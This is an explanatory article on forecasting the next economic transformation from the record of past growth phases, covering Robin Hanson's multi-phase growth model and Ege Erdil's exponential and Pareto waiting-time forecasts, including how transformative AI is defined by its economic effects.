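# Forecasting the next economic transformation from past growth and the waiting times between transitions

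## What it means to forecast an economic transformation from history

Forecasting an economic transformation from history means using the record of past accelerations in world growth to estimate when growth will next speed up sharply. World output doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and about every 1,000 years among farmers. Since the Industrial Revolution, it has doubled every 10 to 25 years. The only two transitions in this record are the agricultural revolution, which began about 10,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution of the last few centuries. Several economists and forecasters have tried to estimate from this record alone when to expect the next transition, without looking closely at any particular technology.

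These doubling times are rough, and authors differ on them. Ege Erdil, in a 2022 essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, uses 100,000, 1,000 and 10 years and allows a factor of two either way. The economist Robin Hanson, writing in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), prefers about 250,000, 900 and 15. Hanson derives his forager figure from population growth, from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people over roughly 2 million years. That is a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings, so each doubling took about 230,000 years. Erdil notes that the forager period may have started much later, around 200,000 BCE, which would cut the doubling time to about 10,000 years. Even then, farmers' output would have grown ten times as fast as foragers'.

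### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product, or world output, is the value of everything the human economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. If the price of bread doubles but bakers bake the same number of loaves, gross world product does not change.

For most of history nobody kept accounts, so researchers have to estimate output from other data, usually population. They reason that most people before the modern era lived close to subsistence, so extra output mostly supported a larger population. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, starts from a series that the economic historian Bradford DeLong built this way. By the same reasoning, he expresses world output as the number of people it could keep alive at a subsistence income. A doubling of output in the distant past therefore means little more than a doubling of population.

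The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. An economy that produces 100 units this year and 103 the next has grown by 3%. The doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at its current growth rate, and one number gives the other. Output that grows continuously at rate g is e^(gT) times as large after T years. Setting e^(gT) equal to 2 and solving for T gives

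T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

At 3% a year, g is 0.03 and the doubling time is about 23 years. The formula also works backwards, from a doubling time to a growth rate:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers | about 100,000 years | 0.0007% |
| Farmers | about 1,000 years | 0.07% |
| Industry, slow end of the range | 25 years | 2.8% |
| Industry, fast end of the range | 10 years | 6.9% |

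At the farming era's growth rate, world output would take fifty years to grow by about 3.5%, which is about as much as it grew in 2025.

In its latest forecast, from October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected world growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.1% a year, the world economy would double in about 22 years, compared with about 20 years at the 2025 rate. Changes of this size matter a great deal to finance ministers, but they are tiny next to those in the table. The doubling time fell by a factor of somewhere between 40 and 100 from farming to industry.

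### Phases, transitions and waiting times

A growth phase, which Hanson calls a "growth mode", is a long period in which output grows at a roughly constant rate. One example is the farming era, when output doubled about every thousand years. A transition, such as the Industrial Revolution, is the change from one phase to a much faster one. Erdil estimates that the move from foraging to farming took about 1,000 years and the move from farming to industry about 200. Each transition took less time than output had taken to double in the phase before it.

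Erdil treats world growth that averages more than 10% a year, for long enough, as roughly equivalent to a transition. At 10%, the world economy doubles in about seven years, three times as fast as now. This threshold is low compared with the two historical cases. Erdil chose it reasoning that a real transition would be very unlikely to fall short of it.

The waiting time is the time until the next transition, measured in years or in doublings of the economy. At today's growth rate, 45 years is two doublings. The record contains two finished waits, the forager and farming phases, and one unfinished wait, the industrial phase. Its length so far is useful as a minimum, but it can't count as a complete observation.

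The hazard rate is the chance that the transition comes in the next unit of waiting, given that it has not come yet. Someone who rolls a die until a six comes up faces a hazard of one in six on every roll, however many rolls have already failed. Other hazards change over time. The hazard of death rises with age, so that a ninety-year-old is much more likely to die in the coming year than a thirty-year-old, while a new restaurant's hazard of closing tends to fall after its early years. The forecast depends heavily on whether the hazard of an economic transition stays level, rises or falls as a phase goes on, and two finished cases are hardly enough to tell.

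A prior is a probability before taking some piece of data into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule is the method for getting from one to the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of a transition within some period, which is odds of 1 to 4. The forecaster then sees evidence that would be twice as likely if a transition were on its way than if one were not. The odds double to 1 to 2, so the posterior is 33%. A forecast from history can use Bayes' rule to update a vague prior about how long phases last with data on past phases. The result can then serve as the prior when adding evidence about the present.

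### The outside view and the inside view

The idea of forecasting from past cases, and ignoring most of what is special about the present one, comes from the psychology of judgment. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that experts making predictions focus too much on the particular case and too little on distributional information, meaning how similar cases turned out. Their corrective procedure begins by choosing a reference class, the set of past cases whose frequencies the forecast will use, and then finding the spread of outcomes within it. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo developed this idea in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Someone taking what they called the inside view forecasts from the plan, the obstacles and the imagined course of events in the case at hand, while someone taking the outside view uses the statistics of a class of similar cases. They blamed the inside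 view for overly optimistic forecasts.

Kahneman's favourite example is a textbook on judgment and decision making that Kahneman and a team were writing for schools. As Kahneman recalled in McKinsey Quarterly, the members each privately wrote down how long they thought a draft would take, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. According to Jason Collins's chapter *The outside view*, the expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and rated the present team slightly below average. Yet the expert's own estimate, written moments earlier, had been in line with everyone else's. The book took eight years to finish and was never used.

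This is a single, well-chosen anecdote, but the method has since been put into practice. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Bent Flyvbjerg presented what he describes as the first use of reference class forecasting on real projects, mainly in transport. A planner estimating the cost of a new rail line can look at many earlier lines and compare each one's estimated cost with its final cost.

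A project planner can draw on many finished projects, but a forecaster of world growth has only two past transitions. Erdil correctly points out that two is the smallest number of cases that gives any sense of how much outcomes vary, but that also makes it the weakest basis for judging the variation. The good record of outside views in project planning comes from much larger classes, so it lends only limited support to a forecast from two cases.

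A forecast also depends on the choice of reference class. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained of "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One commenter had put the expectation of an AI-driven upheaval in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, and given that class a success rate of zero. Hanson had put the same event in the class of past jumps in economic growth, which have happened. Both took an outside view and reached opposite conclusions. For growth forecasts, Hanson's class has one clear advantage, which is that its members are changes in the quantity being forecast. The other class contains beliefs, and we can't directly infer how often growth accelerates from how often people have been wrong about a new age.

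Inside views also differ from one another. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes one that points towards slower growth. Even on the United Nations' high projection, population growth falls from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Output per person in the United States has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration, and countries that grow faster, as Japan once did, tend to slow down when they catch up. Together, these facts suggest world growth of 2.5% a year or less, which means a doubling time of 28 years or more. The short-run forecast in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) is also an inside view. It assumes an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel in 2026, and ABC News reports further assumptions, including that the boom in demand for AI will moderate. Many AI forecasters reason just as closely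 from details but expect growth to rise steeply.

Roodman thinks that disagreement between the outside and inside views often helps a forecaster. He does not think the outside view should automatically override the inside view, or that forecasters need a formula for combining the two.

### Why AI forecasters took up the method

Transformative AI is AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Erdil likewise defines it as a development in AI that triggers such a change of phase. Because the definition concerns effects rather than abilities, an AI system could pass every examination and write most of the world's software without being transformative, if world output kept doubling every twenty years or so. Since forecasters define transformative AI by comparison with two past events, it is natural to ask how often such events occur.

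By this definition, the arrival of transformative AI is always a transition, but a transition could have another cause. The chance of transformative AI by a given date therefore cannot be higher than the chance of a transition by that date. If someone puts the chance of a transition at 30% and thinks AI would be the cause in two cases out of three, their chance of transformative AI is 20%. The historical record has no bearing on how often AI would be the cause. As Erdil observes, someone in 1400 would have had great trouble guessing that industry would dominate the next phase, because industry was not growing especially fast at the time.

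The case for AI as the likely cause therefore has to come from the inside view. Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that even a spectacular improvement in one small sector cannot speed up the whole economy by much. Human labour is different because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and machines that could do most mental work would relieve a shortage that affects every sector.

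A second reason to forecast from history is distrust of detailed stories. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson complained that people nearly always wrote about such a future by imagining step by step how it might happen, and that errors pile up quickly in such reasoning. In a 2022 Metaculus essay, Erdil saw much the same habit in AI forecasts based on the size of neural networks and the computing power needed to train them. He accepts that such evidence is useful, but asks forecasters to start from a prior that does not depend on it.

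Erdil adds that, judging by the past two cases, one could not have seen a transition coming more than about half a doubling time ahead, which today would be roughly a decade. If this is right, ordinary growth of 3% this year is poor evidence against a transition later in the century. Two cases are not much to build a rule on, and a transition driven by AI might well be easier to see coming, since so many people are now looking for it. Still, Erdil's point explains why these authors do not think steady recent growth refutes their forecasts.

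Anyone who wants to turn the record into a date has to make four choices:

- What counts as a transition. Farming and industry give two cases. Hanson sometimes adds earlier changes, such as the appearance of animal brains, which makes the class larger but its members less alike.
- What unit to measure the wait in. It could be years, doublings of output, or some measure of human effort. A phase that is very long in years may be quite ordinary in doublings.
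- What distribution the waiting time follows, and in particular whether the hazard rate stays constant or falls as the wait goes on.
- Whether growth jumps or climbs. Hanson models history as a series of phases with a steady rate in each, while Roodman fits a single curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

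## Growth as a series of phases: Hanson's model and its forecast

Hanson put the first version of his growth model online in 1998 and revised it until the end of 2000. Economists had already modelled single transitions, above all the Industrial Revolution, as a change from one steady growth rate to another. Hanson modelled all of human history this way and used the lengths and growth rates of past phases to forecast the next one. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he was the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period. Later forecasters, including Erdil in *Phase transitions and AGI*, have built on his phases.

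### The data

The model uses 54 estimates of world output from 2 million BC to 2000, most of them DeLong's. For dates before 10,000 BC, DeLong had relied on one author's forty-year-old speculations. Hanson replaced these with two newer population estimates, of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

These two points cover more than 99% of the period, while the other 52 describe the last 12,000 years. They fit steady growth, since at the foragers' doubling time of about 230,000 years, 10,000 people become about 430,000 by 750,000 BC. But a smooth curve is easy to draw through so few points, and the study behind the first estimate reports only that exponential growth could not be rejected. If forager numbers crashed and recovered many times, this series would not show it.

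### Four exponentials added together

An exponential is a quantity that doubles at fixed intervals. In the first version of the model, world output is the sum of several exponentials, each with its own starting size and doubling time. One can think of each as a sector of the economy.

Suppose an old sector produces 1,000 units and doubles every 1,000 years, while a new sector produces 1 unit and doubles every 15 years. After 75 years, total growth is still only 0.2% a year, so hardly anyone would have noticed the new sector. After 150 years, the two sectors are about the same size and total growth has reached 2.3%. After 225 years, it is 4.5%, close to the new sector's rate. Total growth rose because the new sector, which grew at a constant rate throughout, came to make up most of the economy.

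Hanson chose the sizes and doubling times that made the squared errors in the logarithm of output as small as possible. With logarithms, being wrong by a factor of two counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1950. He got the best result with four exponentials, and listed the growth of animal brains alongside them for comparison:

| Phase | Doubling time | Largest from | Speed-up over the phase before | Doublings of output |
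|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Foragers | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.7 |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | about 270 times | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | about 15 times | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4 times | more than 6.3 |

For the last column, Hanson compares output at the end of a phase with what the earlier phases alone would have produced by then. The 7.5 doublings for farming amount to a 180-fold increase.

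The average error of this fit is 1.8%, mostly from swings that last 500 to 1,500 years. Hanson also fitted a hyperbola, a single curve on which growth keeps speeding up, but it had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison is a little unfair to the hyperbola, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers (a size and a growth rate for each) and a simple hyperbola has only two or three. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a commenter who had built a rival growth model complained that Hanson, like others in the debate, never systematically addressed how to measure fit while also favoring models with few parameters.

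Hanson labeled the 58-year phase with question marks instead of a name, and thought it served only to slow the transition from farming to industry. If the phases were simply added together, growth would go from the farming rate to the industrial rate in roughly a century, but the actual transition took longer.

### Letting a transition be sharp or gradual

The second version drops the unnamed phase and joins the remaining three with a formula that allows for slow transitions. Economists call it a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, and use it to combine inputs that can partly replace each other:

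C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the size of the old phase, y is the size of the new one, and a sets how sharp the transition is. When a = 1, the formula is a plain sum. When a is very large, the total is almost equal to the larger phase, so the economy switches to the new growth rate the moment the new phase overtakes the old. As a falls towards 0, the transition slows. Hanson describes a = 0 as the product xy, which grows at the sum of the two growth rates. The formula is actually undefined at a = 0, and close to it growth stays near the average of the two rates, but in either case the transition never finishes.

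It is easier to see what a does from the growth rate. If the old phase grows at rate g_x and the new one at g_y, the whole economy grows at

g = (x^a · g_x + y^a · g_y) / (x^a + y^a).

This is a weighted average. If a new phase is a hundredth the size of the old one, it gets about 1% of the weight when a = 1, too little to notice, and 39% when a = 0.1. When a is low, a new phase therefore raises growth while it is still tiny, and the old phase keeps holding growth down long after the new one has overtaken it.

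Hanson applies the formula twice, first to foraging and farming, and then to the result and industry. The best fit is:

| Phase | Doubling time | Largest from | Speed-up over the phase before | Doublings of output | Value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 | – |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

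This version also has eight adjustable numbers: three sizes, three growth rates and two values of a. Its average error is 1.7%, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller than that of the four-exponential sum. Hanson prefers it, though the two fit the data almost equally well.

The high value of *a* for farming means that farming mostly replaced foraging, which makes sense to Hanson because the two competed for land and labour. The low value for industry means that industry and the older economy complemented each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better tools for farmers.

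By these numbers, the transition to farming took about 2,400 years, and the transition to industry takes about 430, from roughly 1800 to 2230. Both are measured from the point where the new phase has 10% of the weight in the growth rate to the point where it has 90%.

The strange starting date of 2020 for industry therefore marks the middle of a long transition. The economy is also still approaching the doubling time of 6.3 years. In 2000, output in Hanson's series was doubling about every 15 years.

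If industry only takes the lead in 2020, much of the modern economy outside farming has to count as part of the "old" phase. Hanson sees this problem and suggests that the new phase might really be organised science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double, and the number of American engineers has doubled every 10 years. He rightly calls this evidence weak. Measures of science grow at different rates (important discoveries double every 20 years), so anyone who looks at several will probably find one that matches the new phase.

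### From past phases to dates

To turn the fitted phases into a forecast, Hanson assumes that the length of a phase and the size of the speed-up at its end are random draws from distributions that don't change over time. Each past phase is then an example of what the next draw might be. Similarly, someone who stayed three years in one flat and five in another might guess that they will leave their present flat after three to five years.

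Hanson measures the length of a phase in doublings, which he counts in two ways. The simpler way is to count a phase's own doublings while it is the largest. In the joined model, industry becomes the largest phase in 2020 and doubles every 6.3 years. It will end after about 48 years if it lasts for 7.6 doublings, as farming did, or after about 56 years if it lasts for 8.9, as foraging did. Hanson gives the dates as 2067 and 2075.

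The other way is to measure how far a phase has raised output above what the earlier phases would have produced. By this measure, industry had gone through 9.2 doublings by 2000, more than foraging or farming did. The joined model then places the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson wrote the paper.

| Model and count | Dates from earlier economic phases | Date from brain growth |
|---|---|---|
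| Four-exponential sum, output gained | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Joined model, output gained | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Joined model, doublings while largest | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

The dates span two centuries, although they all come from the same data and author. The earliest, 1963, comes from the unnamed 58-year phase that Hanson doubted.

The right-hand column depends on how fast animal brains grew. Hanson uses two trends from the fossil record of the last 550 million years. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together, these trends imply that the largest brain doubled in size every 34 million years, or about 16 times before humans appeared.

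The brain phase seems a poor guide to how long an industrial economy lasts. Brain size isn't economic output, as Hanson admits, and the trend follows whichever species had the largest brain at the time. Still, the phase's count of 16 is much larger than the others, so it gives the latest date in every row. Without it, the second row would contain only dates that have already passed.

### A doubling time of two weeks

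Hanson forecasts the speed of the next phase in the same way. In the joined model, growth sped up three times, by factors of roughly 150, 250 and 145. Dividing 6.3 years by each factor gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks doubles 26 times in a year and so grows 67 million times larger.

Hanson calls this estimate remarkably precise, but its precision depends on the version of the model. In the four-exponential sum, the same method gives next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, an 80-fold range. The joined model's estimates agree only after Hanson merges two modest speed-ups, of 15 and 4 times, into one large one. One of the three remaining factors also compares the growth of foragers with the growth of brains, so only two are speed-ups between economic phases.

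The change would come quickly even if the next transition were as gradual as the one to industry. Hanson gave a year-by-year example in a popular essay, which Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list under the title *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. Suppose the world economy grows by 6% in 2040 and growth normally varies by half a point. The increase in 2041 would look like an ordinary fluctuation. Growth would then be 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. People who waited to see the change would have very little time to prepare for it.

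Hanson does not expect such growth to last. Even if the economy doubled only every two years in the next phase, and the phase lasted twenty doublings, more than any phase so far, it would be over in forty years. He thinks this growth would run into physical limits within a few decades at most.

Hanson's simplest explanation for why growth jumps is that each new phase needs an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology, so nobody could have started it earlier. This would explain why phases last for similar numbers of doublings. But even if it is right, there may not be another such threshold, or the economy may not be able to grow fast enough to reach it.

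### The test on data up to 1900

Hanson checked the model by refitting it using only data up to 1900 and seeing what it predicted for the next century. In his series, world output grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The four-exponential sum predicted 35-fold growth, while the joined model, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold.

The difference is smaller in annual terms, since 22-fold growth in a century is 3.1% a year and 37-fold growth is 3.7%. The joined model's main error was in the date. Its estimate of when industry becomes the largest phase was 2060 using data up to 1900, and 2020 using the full data. The estimated industrial doubling time changed only from 6.4 to 6.3 years. Hanson concluded that the model is less reliable for timing than for growth rates.

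This was a fairly easy test because the Industrial Revolution was well under way by 1900, so the model only had to continue a change already in the data. Hanson also knew how the twentieth century had gone when he decided how many phases to use.

A harder test would be to forecast industry from inside the farming era. A forecaster in 1700 with Hanson's figures would have had only one finished economic phase to go by, foraging, which lasted 8.7 doublings. If farming lasted as many doublings, at 860 years each, it would end in about 2780. In the four-exponential sum, farming stops being dominant in 1730. The forecast would have been only 1.2 doublings too late, but at farming's growth rate that is about a thousand years.

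### The forecast seen from 2026

Three of Hanson's sample dates, 1963, 1976 and 1996, had passed before he published them, and no transition to a much faster phase has come since. This is only limited evidence against his model. If the lengths of phases are independent draws from one distribution, the third of three phases has a one in three chance of being the longest, so it is not surprising that industry has outlasted the other two by one way of counting.

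The growth rate is a bigger problem. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 12% a year, and world growth has not come close to that. The joined model doesn't predict such fast growth yet, because its transition to industry is so gradual. With Hanson's fitted numbers, it predicts world growth of about 5.9% in 2026, passing 10% only around 2200. The IMF expects 3.1% for 2026, roughly half the model's figure. The four-exponential sum is closer but still too high, since a doubling time of 15 years means growth of 4.7%.

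Measurement probably explains part of this gap. DeLong's preferred series includes an allowance for the value of new kinds of goods, which makes modern growth look faster than it does in ordinary national accounts. But the joined model also implies that growth should have kept rising after 2000, and the allowance doesn't obviously explain why it hasn't.

AI may still raise growth, though perhaps not as far as the fitted rate. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they think growth above 10% in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable guess. At that rate an economy doubles every 14 to 18 years, about the pace in Hanson's data for the late twentieth century.

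Slower growth would make the forecast dates much later. Hanson's dates of 2067 and 2075 assume that industry doubles every 6.3 years from 2020. If it doubles every 22 years, as world output does now, the same numbers of doublings take until about 2187 and 2216. The forecast of speed changes much less. Dividing 22 years by 145 and by 250 gives a next doubling time of between one and two months, which would still be far faster than any growth yet experienced. This supports Hanson's conclusion from his own test that the dates depend on details the data can't settle.

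Fitting the model's eight adjustable numbers to 54 data points is reasonable enough for describing the past. But the forecast uses those points only indirectly, through the fitted lengths and speed-ups of three economic phases, and more data on the farming era would not add another phase.

### What Hanson has said since

Hanson has stated the forecast with varying confidence. In a mailing-list announcement of June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he wrote that a faster phase might begin within 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In another article published that month, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he used a quite different model, based on the supply of and demand for investment capital, and suggested that fast growth was about a century and a half away. He based both estimates on historical trends, but they differ by about a hundred years.

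In the paper's May 2000 abstract, Hanson wrote that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the December 2000 abstract, he wrote more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new phase might appear, but he shortened its doubling time from weeks to days. He also summarized the pattern in round numbers, with each phase raising output by a factor of a few hundred and growing a hundred times faster than the one before.

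*A note on historical economic growth*, on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, quotes a passage from the 2000 paper that has "could see" in place of "will likely see" and gives a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". Cold Takes treats the forecast as a reasonable best guess but notes that there is no strong reason for phases to follow a regular pattern. That seems right. The model gives a reason to take another transition seriously, but it is weak evidence that one will come in any particular decade.

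In the 2004 essay, Hanson expected a new phase within about the next seven doublings of the world economy, which he took to mean seventy years. Industry had then doubled a little over nine times, so about seven more doublings would match the sixteen of animal brains. At the essay's pace of ten years per doubling, the economy would have doubled twice by now, but at the growth rates of recent years it has doubled about once.

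When reposting the essay, Finney asked how copies of human brains running on computers could quickly push the world economy into much faster growth. Hanson had argued elsewhere that no single technology was likely to do this, because the economy takes a long time to absorb even very useful technologies like the computer. The essay's partial answer is that machines that can do almost everything people do could multiply as fast as the economy needed them. This explains why growth could eventually become very fast, but not why firms would adopt such machines within a few years.

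In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson counted nine doublings for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, which made the next transition look "already overdue". By comparison with brains, he expected it around 2075. He also wrote that a speed-up of between 60 and 250 times would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month, but 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. A range of roughly a week to a month requires starting from the joined model's doubling time of 6.3 years, a speed the economy had not reached.

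Hanson soon softened the article's opening line, in which he "expects" a break greater than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called the wording a bit too bold and said that he had written only "may" in his own last draft. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) mostly leaves dates aside and describes the society that emulated human brains might form.

In another post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson repeated that within a century or so the economy should change, over five years, to doubling every month or faster. One reader replied that this was not much of a prediction, since hardly anyone would be alive in 2130 to remember it. The complaint is fair, because a forecast with a window of a century can't be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. For now, it can only be tested against past data and the growth rate in the meantime.

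Hanson used to picture a rapidly growing world economy, but in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he writes that he now expects an economic decline and a pause in innovation that will begin in about 40 years and last for several centuries. He expects low fertility to shrink populations and therefore the economy, which in turn stops innovation until small religious groups with many children have grown large enough to replace the present culture. He sees only an "off chance" of human-level AI before then. Moll and Imas, by contrast, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening.

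In September and October 2026, Hanson was writing mostly about morality and cultural drift, and suggested in one post that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely. His growth model cannot represent such a future, because the economy never shrinks in any of its phases.

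## How many more doublings? Exponential and Pareto waiting times

Hanson derived dates from the record by assuming that industry would last as long as one of the earlier phases, which gives a few possible dates but no probabilities. In the 2022 essay for Metaculus, Erdil treats the length of a phase as random, chooses a probability distribution for it, and estimates that distribution from the past phases. This gives a probability for every possible wait.

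Erdil estimates the wait for the next transition from three data points. Foraging lasted 8.9 doublings, farming lasted 7.5, and industry has lasted at least 10 so far. He takes the first two figures from different versions of Hanson's model. The median wait is about 11 more doublings if waiting times follow an exponential distribution, and about 175 if they follow a Pareto distribution. At 20 years per doubling, those waits are some 220 and 3,500 years.

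### The exponential model

An exponential distribution describes a wait whose hazard rate never changes. If the hazard is λ per doubling, the chance that a phase lasts more than d doublings is

P(D > d) = e^(−λd).

At λ = 0.1, a phase has roughly a 10% chance of ending in each doubling and a 37% chance of lasting more than ten doublings. Erdil doesn't know λ, so he starts with a prior over its possible values and updates it on the three numbers.

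His prior is proportional to 1/λ. It gives the same weight to rates between 1% and 10% as to rates between 10% and 100%, because both ranges span a factor of ten. Statisticians call it the Jeffreys prior for this problem. Its attraction is that the forecast would be the same if someone counted triplings of the economy instead of doublings. It is also "improper", meaning its total weight is infinite, so it only becomes a probability distribution after it is updated on some data.

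The probability density for a phase that ends after exactly d doublings is λe^(−λd). Multiplying the densities for 8.9 and 7.5 gives λ²e^(−16.4λ), and multiplying that by the prior gives

λ e^(−16.4λ).

This is a gamma distribution, which describes a positive quantity using two parameters, the shape and the rate. Here the shape is 2, the number of finished phases, and the rate is 16.4, the total number of doublings those phases lasted.

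The industrial phase has not finished, so we can't put its full length into the formula. But it has already lasted ten doublings, which is evidence about the hazard because a phase is more likely to last that long if the hazard is low. The chance of surviving ten doublings is e^(−10λ), and multiplying by it changes 16.4 to 26.4.

Of two candidate rates, 5% and 20% per doubling, the finished phases slightly favour 20%, by a factor of about 1.4. But at 20%, only 14% of phases would last more than ten doublings, compared with 61% at 5%. Together, the evidence favours 5% by more than three to one.

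To get the forecast, average the chance of surviving another r doublings over all possible rates, with each rate weighted by its posterior probability:

P(more than r further doublings) = ∫ e^(−λr) · 26.4² λ e^(−26.4λ) dλ = (26.4 / (26.4 + r))²

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The median is the r at which this equals one half, which is 26.4 × (√2 − 1), or 10.9 doublings. For two doublings, the formula gives (26.4/28.4)² = 0.864, so the chance of a transition within that time is 14%. Within five doublings it is 29%.

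Erdil averaged by simulation, drawing many random rates and phase lengths, and also reports about 14% for two doublings. The match confirms that he counted the survival of the industrial phase as evidence about the rate, because otherwise the answer would have been 21%. Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest*, which lists the essay among the winners, puts the model's median at about 10 doublings, a little below the exact figure.

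### Why an unknown rate means a longer wait

Erdil also gives a quicker estimate. Industry has lasted about ten doublings, so the chance of a transition might be about 10% per doubling. That puts the median at about seven more doublings, four fewer than in the full model.

About half of the gap comes from the rate itself. The record contains two transitions in 26.4 doublings, or 7.6% per doubling, and if that rate were known exactly, the median wait would be 9.1 doublings. The other half comes from uncertainty about the rate, which has a 90% posterior probability of lying between 1.3% and 18% per doubling.

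This uncertainty matters most for long waits. If the hazard were known to be 10%, the chance of more than 50 further doublings would be 0.7%. In Erdil's model the chance is 12%, because low hazards remain possible and produce most of the very long waits.

A forecaster using this model would also think a transition less likely as more doublings passed without one. They would now estimate the chance of a transition at about 7.6% per doubling, but after ten more doublings without one, their estimate would fall to 5.5%. The true hazard is constant by assumption, so only the forecaster's estimate of it changes. Similarly, someone who has waited an hour for a bus on an unfamiliar road begins to suspect that buses are rare there.

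### The Pareto model

In a Pareto distribution, the hazard really does fall as the wait goes on, like that of a restaurant that has survived its early years. Erdil included it because it allows for a lot of uncertainty and so gives a cautious forecast. A Pareto variable can't start at zero, so he applies it to D + 1, the number of doublings plus one:

P(D + 1 > y) = y^(−α).

The exponent α sets how quickly the probability of a phase falls with its length. The hazard is α/(D + 1), so at ten doublings it is an eleventh of its initial value. A phase that has lasted ten doublings is as likely to reach 21 as a new phase is to reach one, since D + 1 doubles in both cases.

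Fortunately the mathematics needs almost no new work. If D + 1 follows a Pareto distribution, its natural logarithm follows an exponential distribution with rate α. Erdil uses the same kind of prior, 1/α, so the earlier derivation applies to the logarithms:

| Phase | Doublings | ln(D + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 8.9 | 2.29 |
| Farming | 7.5 | 2.14 |
| Industry so far | at least 10 | at least 2.40 |
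| Total | | 6.83 |

The total of 6.83 takes the place of 26.4. The further wait also has to go onto the logarithmic scale, where r more doublings become x = ln((11 + r)/11). The forecast is

P(more than r further doublings) = (6.83 / (6.83 + x))².

For two more doublings, x is ln(13/11), or 0.167, and the chance of a transition within that time is 5%. The median x is 0.414 × 6.83 = 2.83. Since e^2.83 is about 17, D + 1 would have to grow from 11 to about 186, which takes another 175 doublings.

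| | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Transition within two doublings (40 years) | 14% | 5% |
| Within five doublings (100 years) | 29% | 10% |
| Median wait | 11 doublings (220 years) | 175 doublings (3,500 years) |
| Upper quartile | 26 doublings (530 years) | 10,200 doublings (200,000 years) |

Erdil gives only the 14% figure in his text, and he plots both forecasts as curves. The other figures are calculated from the two formulas, assuming each doubling takes 20 years.

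Given the same three numbers, the two models therefore produce medians that differ by a factor of 16. Their near-term forecasts differ by a factor of only about three, and both make a transition in the next 40 years unlikely. Their upper quartiles differ by a factor of nearly 400. Even counting animal brains, no phase in the data lasted longer than 16 doublings, so the models' predictions about hundreds or thousands of doublings depend almost entirely on the choice of formula.

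### Is a heavy tail physically possible?

Erdil prefers the exponential model and relies mainly on it. His main reason is that the number of doublings is already a logarithmic measure of growth. Ten doublings make the economy about a thousand times larger, and a hundred make it about 10^30 times larger. A distribution that gives substantial probability to thousands of doublings therefore gives substantial probability to unimaginable amounts of output. Erdil asks how confident anyone can be that 9,000 doublings are physically possible, yet the Pareto model puts about a quarter of its probability beyond that number.

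Taken strictly, the objection also applies to the exponential model. Even with a known hazard of 10%, each further doubling doubles output but is only about 10% less likely to be reached than the one before, so the average future output is infinite. An unknown rate makes the problem worse, because the formula (26.4/(26.4 + r))² is itself a kind of Pareto distribution, so Erdil's "thin-tailed" alternative also has a fairly heavy tail. The important difference between the forecasts is how much of each lies beyond what is physically possible, and measuring that requires a ceiling on output.

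*This Can't Go On*, a 2021 essay by Karnofsky, argues that there is a limit to how many more times the world economy can double. Suppose it grows by 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, or about 234 doublings, it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling much faster than light. Every available atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's.

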